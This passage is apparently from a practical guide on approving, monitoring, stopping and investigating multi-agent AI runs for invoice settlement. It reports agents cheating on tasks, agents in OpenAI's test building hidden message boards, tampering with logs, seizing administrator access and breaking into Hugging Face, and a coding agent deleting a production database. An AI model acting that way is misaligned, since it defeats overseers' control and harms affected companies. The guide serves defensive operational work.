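A trial's result doesn't carry over to another model, even if nothing else changes. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates below are averages over 25 scenarios, some taken from Gray Swan's front page and the other rates from Faisal's article.

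| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences between models mean little, because the uncertainty for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Large differences are hard to dismiss, and they appear even between models from the same developer, so switching to a cheaper or older version can matter as much as switching to a competitor's model. AISI's runs also differed between models, with unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models.

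These rates are most useful for deciding which models to try first. They don't predict how many invoices a model would settle dishonestly, because Gray Swan's scenarios differ from the company's work. They also cover only one kind of risk. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in documents, so a company that switched to one of them for that protection might end up with more cheating.

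## Approving the run and controlling later changes

A successful trial is evidence about one version of the system, so the operator should approve only that version. An approval such as "The invoice agents may run" is too vague, because it would still seem to apply after someone changed a prompt, the model or the list of invoices.

### What the approval has to fix

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. If anyone changes a single character, the hash changes too, so it identifies the exact script and prompts that the operator approved. But the script's hash alone isn't enough, because other things also affect what the agents do. Anthropic documents several for Claude Code:

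- A script can request a model by an alias such as `opus`, which normally means whichever version the alias points to that day. A full model ID avoids this.
- The instructions for a type of agent can be in a separate file. If someone edits that file, Claude Code usually loads the change within seconds, and the next agent of that type follows the new text.
- A saved workflow can receive its input at launch, so an unchanged script can process a different list.

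The runtime version also matters, because an update can change retries, limits or permission checks. Companies can use two settings to define an approved range of Claude Code versions (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Code closes at startup if its version is outside that range.

The trials have processed 260 of the 600 invoices, so the record for the full run covers the other 340, with lower limits to match. The names, codes and version numbers are invented.

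| Item | Approved |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Settle the 340 disputed invoices that remain after the trials |
| Script and programs | Version 14, hash `7c1e…a94f`; includes `settleOnce` and the standard letters |
| Prompts and settings | Hash `b820…16dd` |
| Model and runtime | `example-model-4-20260915`, no substitutes; runtime 3.2.1 |
| Agents' access | Each reader or checker: read one dispute's files and ledger record. No shell, email or internet |
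| `settleOnce` access | Record settlements; send standard letters to addresses in the company's records |
| Data | List of 340 invoice numbers, hash `05fa…c37b` |
| Never allowed | Offers above the invoiced amount; changes to bank details; invoices not on the list |
| Limits | Three rounds; 4,080 agents, 16 at a time; two attempts each; 150,000 tokens and 15 minutes per attempt; 20 tool calls per agent; $340 in total; two emails a minute |
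| Staff decisions | All settlements for suppliers due more than $5,000 in total, trials included; 30 others at random in each round |
| Known risk | No serious error in 260 trial invoices, which is still consistent with about four in the next 340 |
| Duration | 8 to 29 December 2026 |
| Can stop the run | Maria Lopez, accounts; deputy Tom Reed |
| Approved by | Head of accounts and lead engineer, 7 December 2026 |

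If disputes close at the rate assumed earlier for the budget, the three rounds will cost about $272, and the limit is 25% above that. In the risk row, the approvers must accept a specific number of possible errors instead of signing a statement that the system is safe.

The program that starts the run should recalculate the hashes, compare the model and runtime with the record, and block the run if anything differs or the approval has expired. Otherwise, the system that runs may differ from the one people approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on this problem, which it calls "approval laundering". The agents must not be able to edit the record or the program that checks it.

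### What a "yes" means in Claude Code

Claude Code's launch prompt contains far less than this record. In the terminal, it displays the planned phases, with options to run the workflow, cancel, or open the script. In the desktop app, the user gets the workflow's name, the list of phases and a caution about token use. Someone can therefore approve a run without having seen a single agent's prompt. How often the question appears depends on the permission mode:

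| Mode | When Claude Code asks |
|---|---|
| Manual, or accepting edits automatically | Every run, unless the user chose "don't ask again" for that workflow in that project |
| Auto | First launch only, or never if the ultracode setting is on |
| Bypass permissions | Never |
| Run by another program, without a user interface | Never, but a rule, the automatic reviewer or the program itself must allow the launch |

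Anthropic has made auto mode the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Any approval of the first launch also covers later ones. An employee who approved a small code audit in September may not be asked again in December, when Claude writes a script that contacts suppliers. The automatic reviewer still checks each agent's task before the agent starts, its riskier actions and its final report, but a person may not have looked at the plan.

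Saved workflows can run without asking for approval, even in Manual mode. "Don't ask again" approves a workflow by name within a project, and a permission rule can also allow one by name. Neither is tied to the script's contents, so a colleague who edits the file may change what runs under an existing approval. According to Anthropic, if a personal workflow and a project workflow share a name, the project's version runs, so the approved name can also refer to a different file.

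Conditions that a user types into the conversation can also stop applying. If an employee tells Claude not to send anything before a review, the automatic reviewer will block matching actions, but that message can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. A rule that denies the action remains in force after the conversation is shortened.

The keyword flaw that let an outsider's comment start a workflow lasted until July 2026. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.209 to v2.1.210 Major Updates* (2026) lists the fix, which also covers webhooks (automatic messages from other services). A company can set 2.1.210 as its minimum version to prevent the use of versions with the flaw.

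### Changes that need a new decision

The company should keep the script, prompts and settings under version control, which stores every version and shows the differences between them. Each approval then refers to one stored version, and the reviewer of a later change can start from those differences.

| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| Edited script or prompt | Read the differences and the code that depends on them; rerun the planted faults and the dry run |
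| Substituted or updated model | Repeat the comparison with a single agent, the trials and the measurements behind the token limits |
| New tool or wider access | Redraw the permission table, trace what outsiders' text can now reach, and rerun the hostile-document test |
| Larger or different dataset | Recalculate cost and expected errors; try a random sample of the new cases |
| New runtime version | Check retries, limits and permission defaults; rerun the simulation at full load |
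| Design that rewrites itself | Pause and review the new version like any other proposal, unless the approval covers bounds instead |

A larger dataset is a change that is easy to overlook because the system itself stays the same. Suppose the company adds 1,200 invoices, and one in 1,000 ends with a serious error that nobody catches. The chance of at least one such error was 45% for the original 600 invoices and is 70% for the new batch.

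Every change needs a new hash, but small changes can be reviewed quickly. A corrected spelling mistake in a standard letter, for example, takes a minute to compare and approve. A person should decide whether to approve it, even if an agent wrote the correction. By default, Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocks Claude from approving its own proposed code changes.

### When the design doesn't exist yet

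Some orchestrators write new agents during the run. The operator can't review these agents' prompts beforehand, and stopping to approve every new agent would defeat the purpose of the design. The operator therefore has to set limits when approving the run, and consider what the worst team of agents within those limits could do.

Suppose the company lets an orchestrator design its own specialists for the 40 most complicated disputes. It could approve these bounds:

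- The orchestrator's own script, prompt and model are fixed.
- Each specialist can read the files of one dispute and change nothing.
- A dispute may use at most six specialists and 400,000 tokens, or $1.20.
- Specialists can't start further agents.
- The result must fit the reader's contract and pass the usual checks.
- If the orchestrator needs anything else, it returns "cannot decide".

This could cost at most $48 per round, and no combination of specialists could email a supplier. A poor design could still produce poor settlements, and the trials will have covered only some of the designs the orchestrator might invent. The company should save every generated prompt so staff can find out later which designs failed.

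The operator also has to test whether each limit applies at every level. In Claude Code, a list of permitted agent types restricts only an agent that runs the main session. Claude Code ignores the same list in a subagent's definition and lets that subagent start other types of agents. Removing the subagent's tool for starting agents prevents this.

### Do people read what they approve?

A common objection is that nobody can review hundreds of agents, so people will approve them out of habit. The evidence largely supports this objection for individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The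 rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for its automatic reviewer, so careful employees may do better. But a study of real work, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had proposed for public projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over that period. Some of the extra approvals would be justified if the agents' code improved, which it may have, but the study didn't measure code quality directly.

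Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful and clicked through familiar prompts. People who make an effort can still check the wrong thing. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected results, but never produced the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on tasks where they found defects and tasks where they didn't.

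The objection is weaker for a single decision about a whole plan. Anthropic's users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those users may just want a different approach, but they evidently read the plan. Experienced users may also supervise by interrupting. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they approve fewer individual steps but interrupt Claude more often.

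### Asking people less often

One reply to the objection is to match the review effort to the possible harm. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. For the invoices, it always blocks changes to a supplier's bank details, always allows reading a dispute's files, and sends large settlements to staff. If large settlements make up the same share as before, staff will have about 34 to confirm, which is less than two hours of work.

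Standing rules for later changes only work if the company decides most cases in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who set standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of this overreach than people who judged each action separately. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me", and most of the overreach that got through did so because they approved it when asked. The result also suggests case-by-case approval can work reasonably well when there are only 18 cases.

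How well staff review an action also depends on what they are shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of the 105, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative, often because it showed a command but not its effect. A useful confirmation prompt for an invoice would show the supplier, the amount claimed, the amount offered and the reason, next to the original documents.

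Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals. The company could also add a few deliberately wrong settlements that `settleOnce` can't carry out. If staff approve them, the confirmations provide little protection.

### Letting another model review

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. But those commands were obviously dangerous, and ordinary actions that go beyond what the user wanted are harder to recognise. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 such actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise overwriting a project's history.

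*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an automatic reviewer's decisions depend on the wording of the user's request. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files but didn't mention that they were entitled to delete only their own. The reviewer let the agent delete someone else's. The researchers recorded 143 actions that exceeded the permitted scope, then had each product's reviewer judge them again, with and without a sentence stating that scope.

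| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The researchers took their scope sentences from the answer key, so an operator who forgets a restriction will get worse results. Stronger reviewing models were no substitute for stating the scope. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 1 of 24 actions in Claude Code, compared with 10 for the usual model, but only because it refused to give detailed judgements and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. It also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another test, up from 23.

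For the invoices, this is a good reason to give any automatic reviewer the purpose, data and "never allowed" rows from the record, and to have ordinary programs enforce whatever they can. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Signing off between stages

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the principle that agents pause before consequential actions and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. Splitting each round into a reading run and a settlement run, with staff sign-off in between, fits this principle. The record of the sign-off should include a hash of the settlement list, so that the settlement run can't use a different list.

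*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't detect an error in its details. For example, a person who sees only "340 settlements ready" can't catch a wrong amount. Checking each settlement separately won't reveal every problem either. If two readers deduct the same $500 credit note, both settlements look correct. Staff should therefore see the settlements grouped by supplier, with every credit note and the invoices that use it.

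Reviewing the random sample of 30 settlements takes about an hour and a half and mainly catches errors that many invoices share. If the system misread a supplier's terms on 34 of the 340 invoices, the sample would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. It would include a single isolated mistake only 9% of the time, so the checkers and programs that examine every settlement are needed to catch those.

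### Two levels of approval

A read-only audit of 50 code files needs much less than the invoice system:

| | Read-only code audit | Invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Worst likely result | A missed flaw that everyone believes the audit would have found | Wrong payments, and emails that nobody can recall |
| Who approves | The developer who needs it | The head of accounts and an engineer |
| What the approval fixes | Script, model, folder, read-only tools, one hour and $10 | Everything in the full record |
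| Review before the run | Read the script and prompts; check what happens to failed audits | All the checks so far, including the four trial stages |
| Decisions during the run | None | Large settlements and a sample in each round |
| Who can stop it | The developer | The named person or the deputy |
| Approval ends | After one run | On 29 December, or at any change |

At 40,000 tokens per agent, the audit's 51 agents cost $6.12, and the developer can approve the run in about ten minutes. The developer should enforce read-only access by limiting the agents' tools, not just by stating it in the request. Anthropic's manual has an example of a restricted agent that can read files, search them and run shell commands. For this audit, the developer should also remove the shell, because a shell command can change a file even when the agent has no editing tool. Blocking internet access keeps the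 code from leaving the company.

If the developer later wants the same agents to repair the flaws they find, most of the script may stay the same. But the agents would need permission to change files, so the ten-minute approval would no longer cover them.

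## Detecting, stopping and repairing a run that goes wrong

The approval record for the invoice system names Maria Lopez as the person who can stop the run. To do that, she has to learn about a problem in time and have a working stop control. She also needs records of what the run has already changed. The company should prepare all of this before launch, because there won't be time to build it once wrong emails are going out.

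### What must exist before launch

The company needs five things:

1. Logs that the agents can't alter
2. A record that links every action to an agent and a run
3. Alerts, each with a person who has to respond
4. A stop control that someone has tested
5. A restore point for everything the system can change

The program that carries out the tool calls should write the log and immediately copy it to storage that the agents' credentials can't reach. An agent's own summary of its work is useful, but it doesn't replace the log. Agents may also try to change logs. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an outside review of OpenAI's July incident, in which agents spent days trying to make the test's scorer accept cheats. Some of their attempts involved tampering with logs. According to OpenAI, none of the tampering it observed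 affected the copies that its graders and monitors read.

Each entry should let staff trace an action back to its cause. For a letter to a supplier, it could look like this:

```
time            9 December 2026, 09:14:22
run             full run, round 1, script version 14
carried out by  settleOnce
proposed by     reader for invoice 512, attempt 1
checked by      checkers 512a, 512b and 512c
action          send standard letter B, key 512-1
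address from    supplier record 88, list version 31
result          email service confirmed
```

If staff find a fault in the supplier list, they can search for every letter that used version 31. Without that line, they would have to check each address by hand.

The best time to test the stop control is during the simulated run at full load. Lopez or her deputy should stop the system while 16 agents are working, then measure the time until the last model call, the last ledger request and the last email. They should use their own accounts, because a stop button that only the engineer has permission to press won't help them.

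### Alerts and the people who answer them

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models, many of the properties that make it possible to monitor them are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The invoice system should therefore not depend on a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning. Ordinary programs can count emails, compare ledger entries with approved settlements and detect blocked connections, no matter how little of their reasoning the agents reveal.

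| Alert | Who responds | First action |
|---|---|---|
| A ledger entry or letter has no approved settlement | Lopez | Pause all entries and letters |
| A supplier reports a wrong letter | Whoever takes the call, then Lopez | Pause all letters |
| An agent tries to reach a blocked address or service | Lead engineer | Pause the run |
| The log receives nothing for ten minutes during a run | Lead engineer | Pause the run |
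| Spending is 25% ahead of the plan | Lead engineer | Check within the hour |
| Twice as many disputes as usual go to staff | Lopez | Check before the next round |

It is easy to forget to set an alert for when log entries stop arriving. If the logging program crashes, every other alert may stop working, and the run will appear to have unusually few problems.

Only a few alerts should interrupt people. A first round with 340 invoices involves 1,360 calls by readers and checkers, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of calls would raise about 14 false alarms. Staff would soon dismiss alarms as readily as people approve permission prompts. The company can collect weak signals in a daily list and phone staff only for the first four alerts in the table.

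How quickly someone has to respond depends on how fast the damage grows. With the rate limit described earlier, the number of letters sent is at most:

```
20 + 2 × minutes until the letters stop
```

That is 80 letters after half an hour and 140 after an hour. Pausing the letters does the company almost no harm, since the settlements are already saved. Lopez should therefore pause them first and then check whether the alert was false.

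### Why stopping the orchestrator may not be enough

Each agent may run in a process of its own, and the services it has called keep working after the orchestrator stops. Anthropic's manual for workflows shows how many different things "stop" can mean in one product:

| What the user does in Claude Code | What happens |
|---|---|
| Stops the whole run | The run stays in the task panel while any of its agents' processes are still running. Stopping it again sends those processes another signal. |
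| Stops one agent | The agent's result is empty, and the rest of the run can continue. |
| Turns workflows off | Nobody can start a new workflow, but a run already in progress continues. |
| Exits the session | The run may stop, or continue in the background if the user chooses that option. |
| Interrupts an agent team | The other members of the team keep running. |

Turning workflows off is the most misleading of these in an emergency, because the company-wide switch only prevents new runs, and an administrator who uses it may think it has stopped everything. It also makes the `/workflows` view unavailable, where users normally watch and stop a run. It is safer to stop the run, wait until its processes have exited, and then turn workflows off so that nobody restarts it.

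Stopping one agent can have side effects too. Under the rule "settle unless a checker objects", a stopped checker's silence counts as approval, just as a crashed checker's does.

A list of running sessions may not show everything that is still active. Anthropic's list of background sessions has no separate rows for subagents, so one row can stand for many agents. It also leaves out sessions open in other terminals, unless the user has moved them to the background.

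Claude Code won't relaunch a stopped workflow until the old agents have exited, which prevents two copies from working at once. But a relaunch can still repeat finished work. This happens after a failure, and stopping a single agent counts as a failure. Correcting a prompt also causes work to be repeated, from the first changed prompt onwards. In a new session, there is no earlier run to continue, so the whole workflow starts from the beginning.

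The repair can repeat the damage, so the company should relaunch only if a program such as `settleOnce` detects actions that have already happened.

An email that has reached the email service will still go out even after every process has exited. So the stop control for the invoice system needs to stop the orchestrator, block `settleOnce` at the ledger and email services, and hold any letters still waiting to be sent. The company uses a different runtime from Claude Code, so the engineer should work through the same table for that runtime before launch.

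### Nine steps of a response

1. Judge the severity. The choice is between treating the event as an ordinary fault and declaring an incident. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from a cybersecurity advisory firm, recommends setting thresholds beforehand for events such as unauthorised access, scanning and attempts to bypass controls. Until staff know more, they should go by the worst explanation that fits the evidence, not the likeliest one.
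2. Pause or terminate the run. Pausing keeps unfinished work and is easy to reverse, so it suits a suspected error in a prompt or a list. Termination is better if the agents are acting outside their permissions, because a paused agent may keep its credentials and someone may resume it by mistake.
3. Revoke credentials. Revoking only the faulty agent's credential disrupts less work. If that agent could have read or received other credentials, those have to go too.
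4. Isolate shared services. The company can shut a service down for everyone or block only the agents. Blocking the agents is enough for the ledger, which staff need, unless the agents may have changed the ledger's own settings.
5. Preserve evidence. Cleaning up first gets the service running sooner, but it can destroy the only record of what happened. Staff should copy logs, messages, prompts and settings before they delete anything, even if that delays the repair by an hour.
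6. Find everything the run touched. Staff can search by run, then by credential, then for other runs with the same fault. They have to decide how far back to look, and the last point at which they know that everything was correct is a good place to start.
7. Notify the people affected. Waiting allows a fuller explanation, but an early warning lets them protect themselves. If a password may have leaked, its owner should hear within the hour. If an offer was $5 too low, the company can check the figures first.
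8. Repair the damage. Staff can reverse actions one at a time or restore a backup, which is faster but also removes correct changes made since.
9. Restore the system in stages. Staff have to decide what evidence each stage requires, just as they did for the trials.

Steps 2 to 4 should take minutes, and different people can do them at the same time. Finding everything may take days, so staff may have to send a first notice before they finish, then correct it later.

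The UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest tests after the incident in its own hacking tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It named three conditions for resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while the tests run, and a review of how it designs the tests and their environments. By 1 October it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing, though more work remained. Naming the conditions early makes it harder to resume just because the pause has become inconvenient.

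### OpenAI's incident, decision by decision

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents that later broke into Hugging Face. The table follows OpenAI's report and gives times in UTC. The package service is the internal software service that the agents had turned into a message board.

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team had seen an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | No response reported |
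| 27 June | A security tool had detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | The package service had failed late on 4 July. Responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that the agents had gained administrator control. | Take the service offline, preserve its storage, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild it |
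| 7 July | Staff had blocked the known weakness and removed the shared credential. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how important the message board was. | Resume the hacking tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool had flagged unusual requests linked to the package service. Nothing yet connected them to Hugging Face. | Investigate |
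| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff had linked the activity to the hacking test | Begin stopping the active runs |
| 20 July | Staff had found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere | Contact Hugging Face, block the test completely and cut network access |

The decision on 27 June is the hardest to defend. Responders had already traced the scanning to its source and knew that the agents were communicating through a service meant for software packages. The agents were scanning OpenAI's own research network, which wasn't their target, so the scanning couldn't be excused as part of a hacking test. A written rule that any activity outside the target stops the run would have required stopping it then, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

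Staff responded much more strongly on 5 July. They took the service offline, replaced it within hours and reported the flaw to its developer, but they treated the event mainly as a weakness in one piece of software. The agents still had the same tasks and the same tendency to look for ways around obstacles, and they reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July. A gradual restart, with a few runs and a person watching the rebuilt service, might have revealed the remaining problem while the damage was still small.

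IANS quotes a similar criticism from Jake Williams, a member of its faculty. He says the security team knew the agents were exploiting the service but didn't add enough monitoring to catch the next attempt, which he calls negligence. In OpenAI's defence, the later attacks used previously unknown flaws, and the pattern is much clearer in a table than it was at the time. But OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

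Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. Staff knew about the message board in May and June, but the leaders of the July response didn't see its significance. Citing a talk by OpenAI, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company deleted the board's messages after the outage. OpenAI had preserved the service's storage, so the evidence probably survived. But deleting the messages doesn't explain why agents wrote them, and other agents had built a new board by the afternoon of 8 July.

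On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. During that time:

- At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a storage service.
- At 15:59, they gained full control of one of the underlying machines.
- At 16:48, they created a new administrator account.

A pause at 13:00 would have prevented all three, even if staff hadn't yet understood the alert.

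No single stop command could have handled the whole clean-up. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages, and shut down six sets of containers the agents had started. At 00:55 they deleted the account from 19 July, more than seven hours after they had begun stopping the runs.

A stolen key that earlier agents had left in storage also made the second incident worse, because agents based on a different model found it and used it to regain administrator access. So "find everything touched" has to include copies and leftovers, not just the accounts the agents are currently using. The models were hard to track down too. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models had stopped, but they found and shut down another version on 29 July.

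OpenAI learned of its role in a break-in at Hugging Face almost by accident. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and the companies realised that they might be investigating the same event. OpenAI announced the incident publicly the next day. If OpenAI had waited to finish its investigation before contacting anyone, it might have taken much longer to make the connection.

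### What OpenAI is changing

OpenAI plans to add a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing plan for safety incidents. Parts of it were still in development when the company published its report in August.

Severity triggers will define which behaviour staff must escalate and what response each severity level requires. OpenAI's examples include attempts to cross a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting around another company's security controls. By that standard, the message board alone would have required escalation in May.

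The procedure will also specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart. Different people may need to make these decisions, because an engineer who can judge whether to stop a test may not be the right person to tell another company about a break-in.

The rules for alerts contain two separate periods of 30 minutes:

1. After a monitor detects worrying activity, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. This is a goal.
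2. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Under the new rule, a serious alert stops a run unless someone finds a reason to let it continue. The usual default is to keep going, which is why the run continued on 27 June when nobody had found grounds to stop it. If the rule had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and both periods had run to the end, the pause would have come by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets.

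The rule's main drawback is false alarms, and a company that gets many of them will be tempted to lower their severity rating. The rule also depends on somebody answering the alarms. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if staff don't respond, and a tool that can stop every test of a given type or every run by a given kind of agent.

The monitors in this system read the models' reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI says the current version of the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is a test on a known incident, so it is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch the next one, especially if reasoning becomes harder to monitor.

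Thirty minutes would be too long for the invoice letters, because up to 80 could go out in that time. The company can keep OpenAI's principle but pause at once and use the 30 minutes to decide whether to resume.

### Backups that survive the agent

Some damage can be reversed only if a good copy exists. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental firms. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, had been working on a routine task in a test environment. The deletion took about nine seconds and disrupted the business for 30 hours.

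After an AI agent deleted the company's database, the interface of PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, wiped the backups too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* adds that Railway then extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to more cases. A delay like this protects well against fast agents because it gives people two days to notice a mistake. The company should also keep at least one backup in an account that no agent's credential can reach.

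Another well-known case turned out not to involve an agent. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeated a claim that an agent had wiped a finished season of a Swedish reality series from a production server. The broadcaster, TV4, denied it. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4's investigation found human error and no AI involvement, and that the programme director blamed a failed backup. The raw footage survived, but the company had to edit the series again, which delayed its premiere from November 2026 to 2027.

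The false report shows why it's important to check the logs before blaming an agent, since misidentifying the cause leads to the wrong repair. The lesson about backups holds even though the report was false. A backup that nobody has restored may not work, so the invoice company should restore a copy of its ledger on a separate machine before launch and time how long that takes.

Restoring the real ledger from a backup would usually be a bad way to fix a few wrong settlements. If staff had recorded 150 payments since the last backup, the restore would erase all 150. Reversing the wrong entries individually keeps the correct ones and leaves a record of both the error and the correction. The backup is for cases where individual corrections would be slower or less reliable than a restore, because too much has changed or it's unclear what changed.

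### Investigating what happened

Repair can start before anyone fully understands the cause, but a full restart should wait until someone does. For the invoice system, the investigation has to establish what changed, which check should have caught it, and whether the same cause affects other runs. The answers come from records made at the time, because an agent asked afterwards why it did something generates a new explanation that may not describe the real cause.

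A thousand agents produce more records than people can read, so investigators will probably use models to search them. A benchmark from September 2026 tested this by giving twelve models the records of another message board that OpenAI's agents had used, on a German wiki, and comparing their reports with one by human investigators. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 51.5% on a score weighted 70% for the findings recovered and 30% for the quality of the summary. More time helped some models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with ten minutes and 48.6% with two hours.

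A model that scores near 50% is useful for finding leads, but not for deciding that an incident is over. The test was also easier than a real investigation in one respect, because the models received a fixed set of records and didn't have to work out what was missing. But a 3,000-word limit may have forced them to leave out things they had found. The invoice company can depend less on such searches by using a database query to answer the most important question, which letters went where.

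It also helps if the investigators don't work for the people they are investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Six days is short for an incident with about 1,200 agents, but it gave outsiders a chance to form their own view. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers. A small company could ask an engineer from another team to investigate. It should also log near misses, such as a blocked connection that did no harm, because the scan of 27 June was a near miss.

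### Legal duties to report

A company's duties to report an AI incident depend on what the run affected, where the company operates and whether it builds models or only uses them. No single law requires companies to report every incident. The rules below are the versions first enacted, so a lawyer should confirm the current ones before launch.

Privacy law is the most likely source of a deadline for a company that uses agents in its office work. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the organisation must also tell them directly. A letter sent to the wrong supplier may count as a breach if it names an employee or a sole trader. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a longer deadline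 and a higher risk threshold for notifying the regulator, so this is one of the rules to check for changes. US states have their own breach laws, which mostly cover particular types of data, such as identity and bank account numbers.

Laws specifically about AI incidents are aimed mainly at developers:

- The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It has a similar duty for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, but the Commission has proposed delaying the high-risk rules. Settling supplier invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.
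- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Neither law would normally apply to a company whose invoice system sent wrong letters, but a supplier's contract may require the company to report any disclosure of confidential prices, and an insurance policy may require prompt notice of a possible claim. Banks, hospitals and listed companies often have further duties. The response plan should therefore list the deadlines, the contact details and the person who decides. Staff should also record exactly when they first learned of a problem, because the deadlines may run from that time.

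### A response plan for wrong invoice emails

Suppose the readers and checkers finish the first round on 8 December, and staff approve the settlements. That evening, an employee sorts the supplier list and accidentally shifts part of the email column, so some suppliers are now listed with another supplier's address. `settleOnce` starts sending letters at 9:00 the next morning. The start-up check passes because the approval record contains hashes for the script, the prompts and the invoice numbers, but not for the address list.

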